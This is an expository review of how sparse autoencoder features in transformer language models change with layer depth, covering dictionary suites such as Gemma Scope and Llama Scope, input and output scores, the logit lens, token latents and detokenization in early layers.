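# How the features found by sparse autoencoders change with layer depth

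## Layers, sparse autoencoders and the claim about depth

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a larger one. It rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a list of many thousands. In language models, many of these directions correspond to something a person can name, such as a particular word, a grammatical construction or a topic. Researchers who train one autoencoder per layer and compare the lists often report that directions near the input correspond to tokens and syntax, those in the middle to meaning (sometimes regardless of the text's language), and those near the output to the word the model is about to produce.

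### From token to prediction

A transformer language model takes in text as tokens: words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. An embedding table turns each token into a vector of, typically, a few thousand numbers. A stack of layers then works on that vector. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward block (also called an MLP), which works on each position separately. Neither block replaces the vector. Each adds its output to it, so that after layer $\ell$

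$$x_\ell = x_{\ell-1} + \text{attention}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell .$$

This running sum is the residual stream. After the last layer, the model multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one row per vocabulary token, to get one score, or logit, per token. A softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

The arithmetic explains why the two ends of the network differ. After the first layer, the vector is the current token's embedding plus two additions, and only one attention step has been able to bring in context. After the last layer, only the unembedding remains, so information can affect the prediction only if it already lies along directions that the unembedding matrix turns into logits. The architecture therefore partly determines both ends of the reported pattern, but not what happens between them or how many layers each end takes up.

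### What a dictionary computes

The usual motive for sparse autoencoders is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents far more features than its vectors have entries and so has to store them in overlapping directions. An autoencoder is an attempt to pull them apart. In the notation of Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, an activation $x$ with $n$ entries passes through an encoder and a decoder:

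$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}.$$

The vector $f(x)$ has $M$ entries, with $M$ much larger than $n$, and nearly all of them are zero on any given token. Each entry is called a latent. Its row in $W_{enc}$ is the direction it detects, and its column in $W_{dec}$ is the direction it writes back. In this report, "dictionary" means one such autoencoder trained on one layer, and "feature" means the property of the text or of the computation that a latent is supposed to represent. Latents and features are distinct because a latent may represent nothing in particular.

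Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a price for using latents:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x)).$$

The function $\sigma$ and the penalty $S$ together produce the sparsity. With ReLU, $\sigma$ sets negative entries to zero, and an L1 penalty (the sum of the entries' sizes) pushes the rest towards zero. TopK keeps the $K$ largest entries and zeroes the others, so it needs no penalty. JumpReLU zeroes every entry below a threshold learned separately for each latent, and its penalty is the number of nonzero entries.

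Suppose four latents have the values 3.0, 0.9, 0.4 and −1.2 before $\sigma$. ReLU leaves three of them active. TopK with $K = 2$ leaves only 3.0 and 0.9, as does JumpReLU with thresholds of 0.5. On another token, where all four values exceed 0.5, JumpReLU leaves all four active and TopK still leaves two. In a comparison of layers, TopK therefore imposes the same number of active latents at every depth, even if representing a token takes more of them at one depth than at another.

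### The measures

**L0** is the mean number of latents active per token. If three tokens activate 40, 50 and 60 latents, L0 is 50. Fifty latents are about 0.3% of a dictionary of 16,384.

**FVU**, the fraction of variance unexplained, is the reconstruction error divided by the error of always predicting the mean activation. If these mean squared errors are 20 and 100, FVU is 0.2 and the dictionary explains 80% of the variance. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) instead divides by the squared length of the activation $x$. If the mean activation in this example has a squared length of 300, the activations have an average squared length of 400, and the same dictionary explains 95% by this definition. Percentages from the two definitions are therefore not comparable, and their curves over layers can differ in shape if the length of the mean vector changes with depth.

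**Delta loss** is the rise in next-token loss when the experimenter replaces a layer's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction and runs the remaining layers. If the loss rises from 2.50 to 2.62, the delta loss is 0.12, and the model gives the correct token about 11% less probability on (geometric) average. FVU and delta loss can disagree. In the Gemma 2 models, Lieberum and colleagues found that FVU was roughly comparable for the residual stream and the outputs of single blocks, but delta loss was consistently higher for the residual stream. They conjecture that a single block contributes only a small part of the stream, so even a large error in its output only slightly changes what later layers receive.

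A **dead latent** never activates on the text sample used to test it. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) reports that 98.8% of the roughly 16,000 latents in a dictionary for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B activated at least once, which leaves about 200 dead. The count depends on the sample, since a latent for a rare surname may look dead on a million tokens but activate on a billion.

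A **dense latent** activates on more than 10% of tokens, for example 240 out of 1,000. The average latent in the dictionary described above, which has an L0 of 50, activates on about 3 out of 1,000.

The **logit lens** multiplies a hidden vector, or a latent's decoder direction, by the unembedding matrix, as if no layers remained. Take a decoder direction (1, 0, −1) and a vocabulary of three tokens whose rows in the matrix are (2, 1, 0) for "cat", (1, 0, 1) for "dog" and (−1, 3, 1) for "the". The products are 2, 0 and −2, so the latent promotes "cat", has no effect on "dog" and suppresses "the". Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, used the same multiplication on a model's own weights and acknowledged the naive assumption that all layers share one embedding space. An unreadable result at an early layer could therefore mean either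 that the latent doesn't affect the output or that later layers still have to convert it to the output embedding space.

### Suites that cover every layer

For some time, most studies of large models trained sparse autoencoders on only one layer, so they could not show how features change with depth. The main cases He et al. list are Anthropic's work on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and OpenAI's work on a layer about five sixths of the way through GPT-4.

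Gemma Scope, from Google DeepMind, gave outside researchers sparse autoencoders for all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B and all 42 of Gemma 2 9B, at three sites in each layer: the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream after the MLP. With two widths per site, that makes 408 autoencoders, or over 2,000 counting the versions at different sparsity levels. For the larger 27B model, it covers only three layers. Lieberum and colleagues used more than a fifth of GPT-3's training compute and saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk. The length of activation vectors can vary by orders of magnitude between layers and sites, so they rescaled each set to the same mean squared length before training, which let them reuse settings across layers.

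What "the features of layer 20" means depends on which activations the sparse autoencoder is trained on. A dictionary trained on an MLP's output covers only what that MLP adds, while one trained on the residual stream covers everything written so far that no layer has erased. A feature that first appears in layer 3 can therefore turn up in the residual stream dictionary for layer 20.

Llama Scope (2024) has 256 dictionaries for Llama-3.1-8B. A quarter of them are transcoders, which predict a feed-forward block's output from its input instead of reconstructing a single vector. He et al. trained the dictionaries with TopK, then replaced that rule with a fixed threshold, so the number of active latents can vary between tokens but averages $K$. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released a smaller set for Llama 3.2 1B. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse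 Languages* (2025) describes these as TopK dictionaries with 131,000 latents on the feed-forward outputs of all layers.

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) extended the DeepMind approach to five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The paper is dated September 2025, and the *Gemma-3-27B* page on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents, dates the release to December. The suite also contains models that span several layers. Training included an extra penalty on frequently active latents. In its aggressive form, the penalty removed every latent above 10% density, so dictionaries trained that way cannot show where in a network dense latents occur.

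Two suites of sparse autoencoders for Alibaba's Qwen models appeared in 2026. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers all layers of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, but only the residual stream. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs of the chat-tuned Qwen3 models. In June 2026, He, Wang and colleagues promised to release the weights in "the coming months".

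| Suite | Models with every layer covered | Sites | Latents per dictionary | Sparsity rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B, 9B | residual, attention, MLP | 16K and 65K (2B); 16K and 131K (9B) | JumpReLU |
| Llama Scope | Llama-3.1-8B | residual, attention, MLP, transcoder | 32K, 128K | TopK, then a threshold |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | residual, attention, MLP, transcoder | 16K, 256K | JumpReLU |
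| *Qwen-Scope* | seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | residual | 32K to 128K | TopK |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | Qwen3-1.7B, 4B | residual, attention, MLP | 16K and 65K (1.7B); 16K (4B) | JumpReLU |

These suites differ in training text, width and sparsity rule as well as in the model, so a difference between two suites' results is weak evidence about the models. Agreement among the suites is stronger evidence.

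### Where the claim comes from, and how to test it

The idea that layers specialise by depth predates these dictionaries. Geva and colleagues studied the feed-forward blocks of a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. Each block computes $f(xK^\top)V$, which has the same form as an autoencoder. Each row of $K$, a key, responds to some pattern in the input, and the matching row of $V$, a value, is what the block then adds to the stream. They sampled ten keys per layer, retrieved the 25 text prefixes that activated each key most, and asked graduate students in language processing to label any patterns. Shallow patterns, often a shared last word, dominated layers 1 to 9, while semantic patterns, such as texts about television shows, were more typical of layers 10 to 16. In a larger test on 1,600 keys, deleting the last token of the prefix changed a key's activation less in the upper layers,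 which is consistent with the labels.

For the values, the team used the logit lens, the multiplication described above, and checked how often a value's top token matched the token that came next in its key's strongest example. The match rate was near zero up to layer 10 and then rose to 3.5%. This is far above the 0.0004% expected from random guessing, but most upper-layer values still had no match.

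This is a two-stage split, because meaning and next-token prediction both rise in the same upper layers and the data don't separate a middle stage from a late one. *Softmax Linear Units* (2022), by Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, describes something closer to the three-stage version, also for neurons: early ones that join split words together, more abstract ones in the middle, and late ones that turn words back into tokens.

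The neuron results are still a fair point of comparison. Ye and colleagues scored feed-forward neurons and dictionary latents on the same interpretability benchmark and found that their scores fell in a similar range. They also found that most of a transcoder's latents had no close counterpart among the neurons of the block it imitates, so a depth pattern in neurons may not appear in latents.

For dictionaries, a testable wording has to fix the layers and the quantities. Take one model, with a dictionary at every layer, all of the same site, width and sparsity rule. Divide the layers into equal thirds, as *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) does; in Gemma 2 9B these are layers 0–13, 14–27 and 28–41. The claim then makes three predictions:

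- The share of latents whose activation follows from the current token, its close neighbours or its syntactic role is highest in the first third.
- The share that respond to the same meaning across different wordings, and across languages, is highest in the middle third.
- The share whose decoder direction raises or lowers the probability of particular next tokens is highest in the last third.

The predictions concern shares of latents, so a single syntax latent at layer 35 would not refute them. A share that stays flat across layers would refute them, as would one that peaks in the wrong third. The division into thirds is only a convention. If a model showed all three stages with the boundaries elsewhere, that would count against this wording more than against the idea behind it.

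The three shares need not add up to one, because the first two predictions are about what activates a latent and the third is about its effect on the output. For example, a latent that activates only on "Barack" and promotes "Obama" counts towards both the first and the third.

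## How a feature is classed by what activates it and by what it does

To count the share of each type of latent in each third of a network, a researcher needs a rule for sorting latents into types. The rule can use either the texts that activate a latent or the latent's effect on the model's output, and the two can lead to very different classifications. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, give the example of a direction that activates mainly on sentences about business competition and promotes words about war. Its activating texts would place it under finance, while its effect on the output would place it under armed conflict. Taken together, the texts and the effect suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

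### Descriptions from activating texts and from promoted tokens

The usual method of describing a latent starts from the input. Researchers run the model over a large corpus, record the latent's activation on every token and keep the passages where it is highest, often with a few where it is lower. A second language model, the explainer, reads these passages and writes a short description of what they share. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call this method MaxAct and compare it with two that start from the output.

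VocabProj applies the logit lens to the latent's decoder direction $v$:

$$w = W_U\,\text{LayerNorm}(v).$$

Here $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, and the layer norm is the rescaling the model applies just before multiplying by $W_U$. The explainer receives the 50 tokens with the highest scores and the 50 with the lowest, and describes those tokens instead of passages. This method takes a single matrix multiplication but ignores every layer between the latent and the output.

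TokenChange runs those layers, so it measures the effect that VocabProj predicts from the weights. The experimenters feed the model 32 random passages of 32 tokens each, hold the latent at a high value and record the average change in every vocabulary token's logit. The explainer then describes the 20 tokens with the highest average change and the 20 with the lowest.

The team drew 40 latents at random from every layer of each dictionary, which came to 4,160 for Gemma 2 2B, 2,560 for Llama-3.1-8B and 2,880 for GPT-2 small, an older 12-layer model. They tested each description in two ways. In the input-based test, a language model read the description and wrote five sentences that should activate the latent and five that should not. The description passed if the latent's mean activation was higher on the first five. In the output-based test, the model being studied continued open-ended prompts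 such as "I think" while the team changed the latent's activation. They did the same with two other latents chosen at random. A judge model then had to pick which of the three sets of texts matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

The table gives the percentage of descriptions that passed each test in three of the settings. The input-based result is before the slash and the output-based result is after it. Most entries have a margin of error of 2 to 3 points.

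| Source of the description | Llama-3.1-8B, MLP | GPT-2 small, residual stream | GPT-2 small, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxAct | 56 / 50 | 44 / 44 | 40 / 34 |
| VocabProj | 20 / 48 | 24 / 43 | 6 / 38 |
| TokenChange | 25 / 53 | 25 / 43 | 6 / 37 |
| MaxAct and TokenChange data together | 66 / 49 | 59 / 47 | 51 / 40 |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a trade-off in which MaxAct does better on the input-based test and the other two methods do better on the output-based one. In these settings, MaxAct leads by 19 to 36 points on the input-based test, while the differences on the output-based test are small and disappear in GPT-2's residual stream. The trade-off is clearer in the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, where VocabProj passed the output-based test for 56.5% of latents and MaxAct for 49.2%. Giving the explainer both kinds of evidence also improved its predictions of which texts activate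 a latent, so the tokens a latent promotes carry some information about what activates it.

Depth affects VocabProj the most. Its descriptions did worse on the output-based test in early layers and gradually improved towards the end of the network. The trend could come from the latents themselves or from the logit lens, which has fewer layers to skip near the output.

The team also compared the MaxAct and VocabProj descriptions of 100 latents by hand, half from Gemma Scope's MLP dictionaries and half from its residual stream dictionaries. They sorted the pairs into four groups:

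- In 41% of cases the descriptions were similar. One latent in layer 3, for example, promotes words for dramatic and frightening stories, and similar words activate it.
- In 23% the two descriptions covered different aspects that combine into a fuller one. A latent in layer 19 activates on political events and milestones but promotes words for days, weeks and months.
- In another 23% the promoted tokens expressed a broader concept than the activating texts.
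- In 13% the descriptions had no clear relation.

The comparison covered only descriptions that had passed both tests, so it left out latents that are hard to describe. Even among the rest, the two kinds of evidence agreed in fewer than half the cases. A study that sorts latents by MaxAct descriptions alone, as many do, can therefore classify a latent differently from a study that looks at outputs. The 100 latents are also too few to show whether agreement changes with depth.

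### Input score and output score

Written descriptions are hard to count. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) replaces them with two numbers per latent. Both use a list $\ell$ of the 20 tokens that the logit lens ranks highest for the latent's decoder direction.

The input score measures how well this list matches the tokens that activate the latent. From each of 20 to 100 sentences that activate it strongly, take the token with the highest activation, and call this collection $T$. The score is the fraction of $T$ that appears in the list:

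$$S_{in} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in \ell\}|}{|T|}.$$

Latent 9508 in layer 8 of Gemma 2 2B has an input score of 0.822. Its five highest logit-lens tokens are all forms of "primary" that differ in capitalization and spacing, and it activates strongly on the same word. 37 matches in 45 sentences would give this score.

The output score measures whether amplifying the latent makes the listed tokens likely. The experimenters give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and add to the latent ten times the largest activation of any latent there. They then find the listed token that ranks highest among the model's predictions. With $r$ for its rank, $p$ for its probability and $|V|$ for the size of the vocabulary, they compute

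$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p, \qquad S_{out} = P_{\text{amplified}} - P_{\text{original}}.$$

Latent 8827 in layer 22 has "hair" and its variants at the top of its list and an output score of 0.808. Words for hair are very unlikely after "In my experience,", so $P_{\text{original}}$ is close to zero. A score of 0.808 then requires a probability of about 0.81, which also ranks the token first. Because Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of roughly 256,000 tokens, the bracket is almost exactly 1 and the score is practically equal to the probability. Even at rank 1,000, the bracket is 0.996.

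The two latents are opposites. The "hair" latent has an input score of 0 because the tokens that activate it are not on its list. Amplifying it moderately turns the prompt "She saw a" into a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair is a mess. The "primary" latent has an output score of 0.000005. Amplifying it moderately has no visible effect, and amplifying it strongly makes the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". This latent does change the output, but its score is near zero because the score is based only on listed tokens, and "school" isn't one of them.

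### What the scores show across layers

Arad and colleagues scored 100 random latents per layer from Gemma Scope's residual stream dictionaries, for a total of 2,600 in Gemma 2 2B and 4,200 in Gemma 2 9B. In both models, latents in the first half of the network tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, and the pattern reversed in the last third. Both scores were low from about 50% to 66% of relative depth, which is roughly layers 13–17 in the 2B model and 21–27 in the 9B model.

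The early and late layers agree with the claim about depth, although the input-dominated region covers more than a third of the layers. The middle layers are harder to interpret, because several different kinds of latent would have low input and output scores. A latent that activates on legal disputes in any wording would have a low input score, because its strongest tokens vary from text to text, and a low output score if it only supplies context for later layers. A latent that marks positions for a later attention head to attend to would also score low on both, as would one that represents nothing in particular. The low scores are therefore compatible with abstract concepts in the middle layers but are not evidence for them. Evidence would require a further test, such as checking whether a latent activates on the same meaning in different words.

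Few latents scored high on both measures, and these may not be a separate type. One in layer 18 has an input score of 0.867, an output score of 0.215 and "contact" at the top of its list. When Arad and colleagues amplified it, the model kept writing "lenses", a word further down the list. A latent in layer 3 for forms of "have" led the model to write "been". Arad and colleagues checked this pattern with pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict, and found that latents with high input scores tended to produce words that often accompany their top token. Some latents that score high on both measures may therefore work like the "primary" latent, except that the usual next word is also on their list.

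The output score helps predict how well a latent works for steering, which means amplifying the latent to push the model's text towards a concept. Amplifying unselected latents produced about 0.5 to 0.6 listed tokens per generated text in the two models. Keeping only latents with output scores above 0.9 raised this to between 1.1 and 1.4. The gain persisted within the later layers alone, so the score does more than pick out latents from those layers. But this test counts the same 20 tokens that the score uses, so some agreement is built in.

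AxBench is a steering benchmark in which a language model separately rates whether the text contains the concept, reads fluently and follows the instruction. On the chat-tuned Gemma 2 9B, keeping only latents with output scores of at least 0.1 raised the average from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. Arad and colleagues report a near-threefold improvement, but they measure it against the benchmark's published results, which their own rerun had already beaten without selection. Selection also removes the concepts paired with the rejected latents, so the averages before and after cover different concepts. The evidence still favours choosing latents by their effects when the aim is to change the output. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) similarly found that replacing some latents ranked highly by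 activation statistics with lower-ranked ones could improve steering.

### Token entropy

A further measure uses only the input side and doesn't need the logit lens. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, take the passages that activate a latent most and add up its activation separately for each distinct token. Dividing by the total gives each token $t$ a share $p_t$, and the token entropy is

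$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t .$$

Suppose a latent's activations add up to 8 on "bank", 4 on "river" and 4 on "shore". The shares are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, so the entropy is 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5 bits. A latent that activates only on "bank" has an entropy of zero, and one that activates equally on 16 tokens has an entropy of 4 bits.

Low entropy is good evidence that a latent is specific to a token, but high entropy is weaker evidence of abstraction. A latent for pronouns at the start of a sentence activates on several tokens but still represents a grammatical category. A latent can also have zero entropy and depend on context, for example if it activates only on "bank" and only when the word means a financial institution. Heap and colleagues, who measured entropy layer by layer in trained and untrained models, accept that it doesn't measure abstractness directly. In their control condition,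 where they replaced the embedding of every token occurrence with random noise, entropy was high even though no token had a consistent representation.

### Whether the logit lens can be trusted in early layers

Both of Arad and colleagues' scores depend on the logit lens, so the scores are meaningless in early layers if the lens's token lists are meaningless there. Arad and colleagues reply that many early lists are coherent and match the tokens that activate the latent. In layer 1 of Gemma 2 2B, a latent whose list consists of forms of "delta" activates on the symbol Δ in formulas. In layer 0, a latent whose list includes "she", "It" and "we" activates on "He" and "She". The two latents have input scores of 0.867 and 0.822, which would be very unlikely if their lists were meaningless.

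The reply works for the input score because Gemma 2 has tied embeddings, meaning it uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors at the start and vectors into logits at the end. If a decoder direction in layer 1 points along the embedding of "delta", multiplying it by that matrix gives "delta" a high score, so the lens identifies the token the model has just read. This is not guaranteed to work in models with untied embeddings, which use two separate matrices.

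Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, compare what activates a latent with what it does, using weights alone, without running text through the model. They make two token lists for each latent. The first, made by multiplying the latent's encoder direction by the embedding matrix, predicts which tokens activate it. The second comes from applying the logit lens to its decoder direction. They count a list as semantic if its top ten tokens have similar spellings, their embeddings point in similar directions, and the scores concentrate on a few tokens. For the logit-lens lists, the thresholds for these criteria are the medians at a layer about two thirds of the way through the network.

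In both Gemma 2 models, the share of latents that passed was high in the first layers, fell in the middle and rose again at the end, averaging about 25%. The two kinds of list gave nearly the same curve. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has untied embeddings, the two curves differed. With the logit lens, almost no latents passed in the early layers, and the share rose to over 50% in the last layer. With the encoder and the embedding matrix, the share was very high at the start and negligible after the first third of the layers. The curves crossed at layer 11 of 32, where both were below 1%.

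The objection holds for Llama but not for Gemma 2, which is all Arad and colleagues tested. Their input score would probably be near zero in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, even though the latents there do detect particular tokens. Building the list from the encoder and the embedding matrix should avoid this problem. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried that combination and rejected it because it scored worse on their input-based test. But they pooled latents from all depths, and pooling hides a method that works well only in early layers. Their Llama sample was also small, at 64 latents. The rejected lists passed for 16% of them and the logit lens for 27%, with overlapping margins of error.

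The reply doesn't help the output score much, because tokens that match what the model has just read may not be the ones the latent promotes, as the "primary" latent shows. A near-zero output score in an early layer therefore means that amplifying the latent doesn't make its listed tokens likely. The latent may still affect the output through other tokens, which TokenChange is better at finding because it covers the whole vocabulary.

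Liu and Deng also tested whether the lists correspond to real effects. They took semantic latents at eight depths in Gemma 2 9B, removed each one on a text where it activates strongly, and measured the change in the logit of its top listed token. At layer 5 the median change was 1.36, compared with 0.04 for a non-semantic latent that was active at the same position and had a decoder direction of similar length. At layer 40 the figures were 7.1 and 0.03. Early latents in this model therefore do influence the logits of their listed tokens. This is consistent with their low output scores, because Liu and Deng recorded the size of the change without its sign. Their test includes the effects of latents that make their token less likely, whereas the output score rises only when a latent makes its token more likely.

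Their definition of "semantic" includes a spelling test, which a list of spelling variants of "pull" passes easily but a list of differently spelled words for court proceedings may fail. Latents for broader meanings are the most likely to fail, so the dip in the middle of Gemma 2 is partly a result of the definition. Failing these tests, like having low input and output scores, shows only which properties a middle latent lacks.

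### Effects on attention

Liu and Deng add that a latent may influence where the model's attention goes, which token lists can't show. Each head in an attention block computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at every position it can look back to, then takes most information from the positions whose keys best match the query. Both vectors are computed from the residual stream, so a latent written there by one layer can alter them in the next.

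To estimate this from the weights, Liu and Deng multiply each decoder direction, after normalising it, by a head's query matrix to get $q_i$ and by its key matrix to get $k_i$. The attention score between latent $i$ as a query and latent $j$ as a key is

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}},$$

where $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of the two vectors. A softmax over all keys then converts the scores of each query into shares of attention. They call a latent a query specialist if, in at least one head, its ten best-matching keys receive more than 95% of its attention. It is a key hub if the ten queries that favour it most give it more than 25% of their attention on average.

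By this definition, 54% of latents in Gemma 2 9B are query specialists, compared with 40% in Gemma 2 2B and 10% in Llama-3.1-8B. Key hubs are much rarer, at 6%, 3% and 1% respectively. These percentages depend on an artificial setup in which every latent in the dictionary competes for attention at once, whereas only a small fraction are active in a real text. Llama's dictionaries are also twice as large as Gemma 2's, which makes it harder for ten keys to receive 95% of the attention. Even so, Liu and Deng found that removing a query specialist from a text changed the relevant head's attention pattern more than removing a matched non-specialist did, in at least 93% of pairs at every layer tested.

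This could give middle latents the positive description they otherwise lack. In Gemma 2, the average score before the softmax is negative in early and late layers and strongly positive in the middle. In Llama it is negative almost everywhere, but its magnitude also peaks in the middle. Liu and Deng treat these as the same pattern, arguing that the sign doesn't matter because a softmax depends only on differences between scores. But this property also weakens their evidence from Gemma 2. They average each query's scores over all keys, and adding the same amount to every score raises that average without changing the attention. For example, scores of 1, 2 and 3 give the same shares as 101, 102 and 103. A high average in the middle layers therefore doesn't show that latents there direct attention more strongly.

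The counts after the softmax avoid this problem, and they show specialists at every depth. In Gemma 2 the counts rise and fall with a period of two layers, matching the model's alternation between attention to nearby text and attention to the full text. Llama doesn't alternate this way, and its counts show no two-layer pattern.

A latent that affects attention can also have the other roles. In Gemma 2, latents with coherent token lists had lower attention scores than the rest at most depths, although the two groups overlapped considerably. In the early layers of Llama, the relation could reverse, and latents that recognise input tokens had the higher scores. Because a latent can detect a token and direct attention at the same time, it is better to record effects on attention as a separate property than to use them to define a middle type.

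## Early layers: tokens, word assembly, syntax and position

Latents near the input tend to have high input scores, meaning they activate on the tokens they promote. This is partly because the residual stream contains little besides token information at that depth. In GPT-2 small, the vector that enters the first layer is the sum of a token embedding and a position embedding. No attention block has run yet, so "bank" at position 7 has the same vector in every document. A dictionary trained on these vectors can represent only tokens and positions.

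In *Understanding positional features in layer 0 SAEs*, Chughtai and Lau (2024) tested a layer 0 sparse autoencoder on every possible input. They added each token's embedding to each of the 128 position embeddings used in the autoencoder's training and recorded which of its 24,576 latents activated. About 50 latents responded to position regardless of the token, and almost none responded to both position and token. The remaining latents, apart from any dead ones, represent tokens and groups of tokens.

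The meaning of "layer 0" varies between suites. This dictionary covers the residual stream before the first layer, whereas Gemma Scope's layer 0 dictionary covers it after that layer's attention and MLP blocks, so the activations already include some context.

In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched the GPT-2 small dictionaries at all 12 layers for latents specific to one word. A latent qualified if at least 60% of its 20 strongest activations fell on the same word, the second-highest activation was at most 70% of the highest, and the token started with a space, which excludes fragments from the middle of a word. Only 364 latents qualified, 91% of them in the dictionary trained on the embeddings and about 30 in the other 11 dictionaries combined.

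The count is lower than the number of latents that track tokens. Without the rule about the space, it rises to 4,227. The rule about the two highest activations can also exclude good candidates, because both activations may fall on the same word. A latent that activates equally on every "told" would fail it. In Llama Scope, the same test found almost none, but a search based on decoder directions found 2,872 single-token latents, all of which activated on their token.

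### Token latents deeper in the network

In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) found far more token latents in the same GPT-2 dictionaries, including at layer 8 of 12. They first examined the activations themselves by running a model on each of 38,000 prompts, then on the prompt's last token alone, and comparing the two vectors at each layer. In every model and layer, more than 20% of the full-prompt vectors were closest to the vector for their own last token or a near-identical token, such as a capitalised variant. Chance would give almost zero in Gemma 2B, which has a vocabulary of 256,000.

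In GPT-2 small, the last three tokens were usually enough to approximate the full activation vector at any depth. The approximation is only geometric. Replacing the full activations with these short-context ones doesn't preserve the model's predictive accuracy, according to a longer online post on *Tokenized SAEs*. But a dictionary is trained to reduce squared error, and the last few tokens matter a great deal for that. Many common tokens and short phrases also occur in the training text more than a million times as often as an arbitrary sequence, so latents that reconstruct them reduce the error often. Dooms and Wilhelm found that reconstruction error was lower for more frequent tokens at layers 5, 8 and 11.

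To see how many latents this accounts for, Dooms and Wilhelm fed the model every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. At layer 8, 76% of the latents responded to at least one isolated token. Some of these may represent broader concepts, since "lawsuit" alone might activate a latent for legal disputes. The researchers therefore checked whether the isolated tokens predicted what activates each latent in longer text. They predicted the strongest activating token for 39% of these latents and at least one activating token for 66%, which is about half the dictionary. According to the paper, no single token activates the other 24% of the dictionary. The online post contains the much stronger claim that no short sequence does either.

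Dooms and Wilhelm also labelled the first 21 latents of this dictionary by hand. Nine each respond to a single token, such as "told" or "recipe", and four each respond to a group of tokens, such as "weeks", "months" and "years". Three each respond to a family of two-token sequences, such as a number followed by "s", as in "20s". The other five depend on wider context or have no clear explanation.

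A dictionary two thirds of the way through the network can therefore still consist largely of token latents, which is consistent with the claim that their share is highest in the first third. Dooms and Wilhelm report that single tokens activate latents most often in early layers and that pairs of tokens become the more common trigger later. They also took the text that activates each latent most, kept only its last token, and added earlier tokens back until the latent activated. At layer 5 a few tokens were always enough, while at layer 10 some latents needed more. These results suggest that the relevant context lengthens gradually, with no sharp boundary between a token stage and the next.

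### A lookup table for tokens

If so many latents only reconstruct the current token, a dictionary could get that part of the activation from a table instead. Dooms and Wilhelm add to the decoder one learned vector for each token $t$ in the vocabulary:

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec} + W_{lookup}(t).$$

The encoder stays the same. Before training, the table is filled with the activation each token produces on its own. Suppose "bank" alone produces the activation (4, 2), and "bank" after "river" produces (4, 5). An ordinary dictionary has to build all of (4, 5) from its latents. With (4, 2) in the table, the latents only have to add (0, 3), the part that comes from context.

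At layer 8 of GPT-2 small, dictionaries with the table needed about 25% fewer active latents than ordinary ones to reach the same reconstruction quality. They reached the ordinary dictionaries' final quality six to ten times faster. Fewer than 5% of their latents activated on any token presented alone. In a blind rating of 20 latents per dictionary, on a scale from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep meaning), the table raised the average from 1.7 to 3.0 with TopK and from 1.1 to 2.9 with ReLU. The samples are small, and Dooms and Wilhelm call these ratings preliminary.

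The table also helped at layers 12, 16 and 20 of the larger model Pythia 1.4B, although the team trained those dictionaries only briefly. With the table, however, 10% to 50% of the latents in layers 5 to 10 of GPT-2 small were dead, in some cases twice as many as without it.

Since the model is the same with and without the table, the share of token latents at a given depth depends partly on the dictionary's design. The table also gives a rough measure of how much token information remains in the stream. After training, its entries kept about 0.6 of each token's isolated activation at layer 5 and 0.5 at layer 11. The decline is slow, but the final values also depend on their initial values.

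### How a model assembles a split word

Tokens are often not words. Llama 2's tokenizer splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which has a related meaning. The model combines such pieces into one representation, a process called detokenization. This has to happen at the last piece, because each position only has access to the text up to that point.

The term comes from Elhage and colleagues' work on neurons, and early evidence also came from studying neurons. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) chose 21 two-word phrases whose meaning differs from that of their parts, such as "social security". They looked for neurons that activate on the phrase but not when either word appears in another pair. They found many in layers 1 to 3 of Pythia 1B that separated the two cases almost perfectly. Each of these neurons also responded to many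 unrelated things, so the model has to combine several of them to identify a phrase. The researchers concluded that merging tokens in this way is one of the main functions of early layers.

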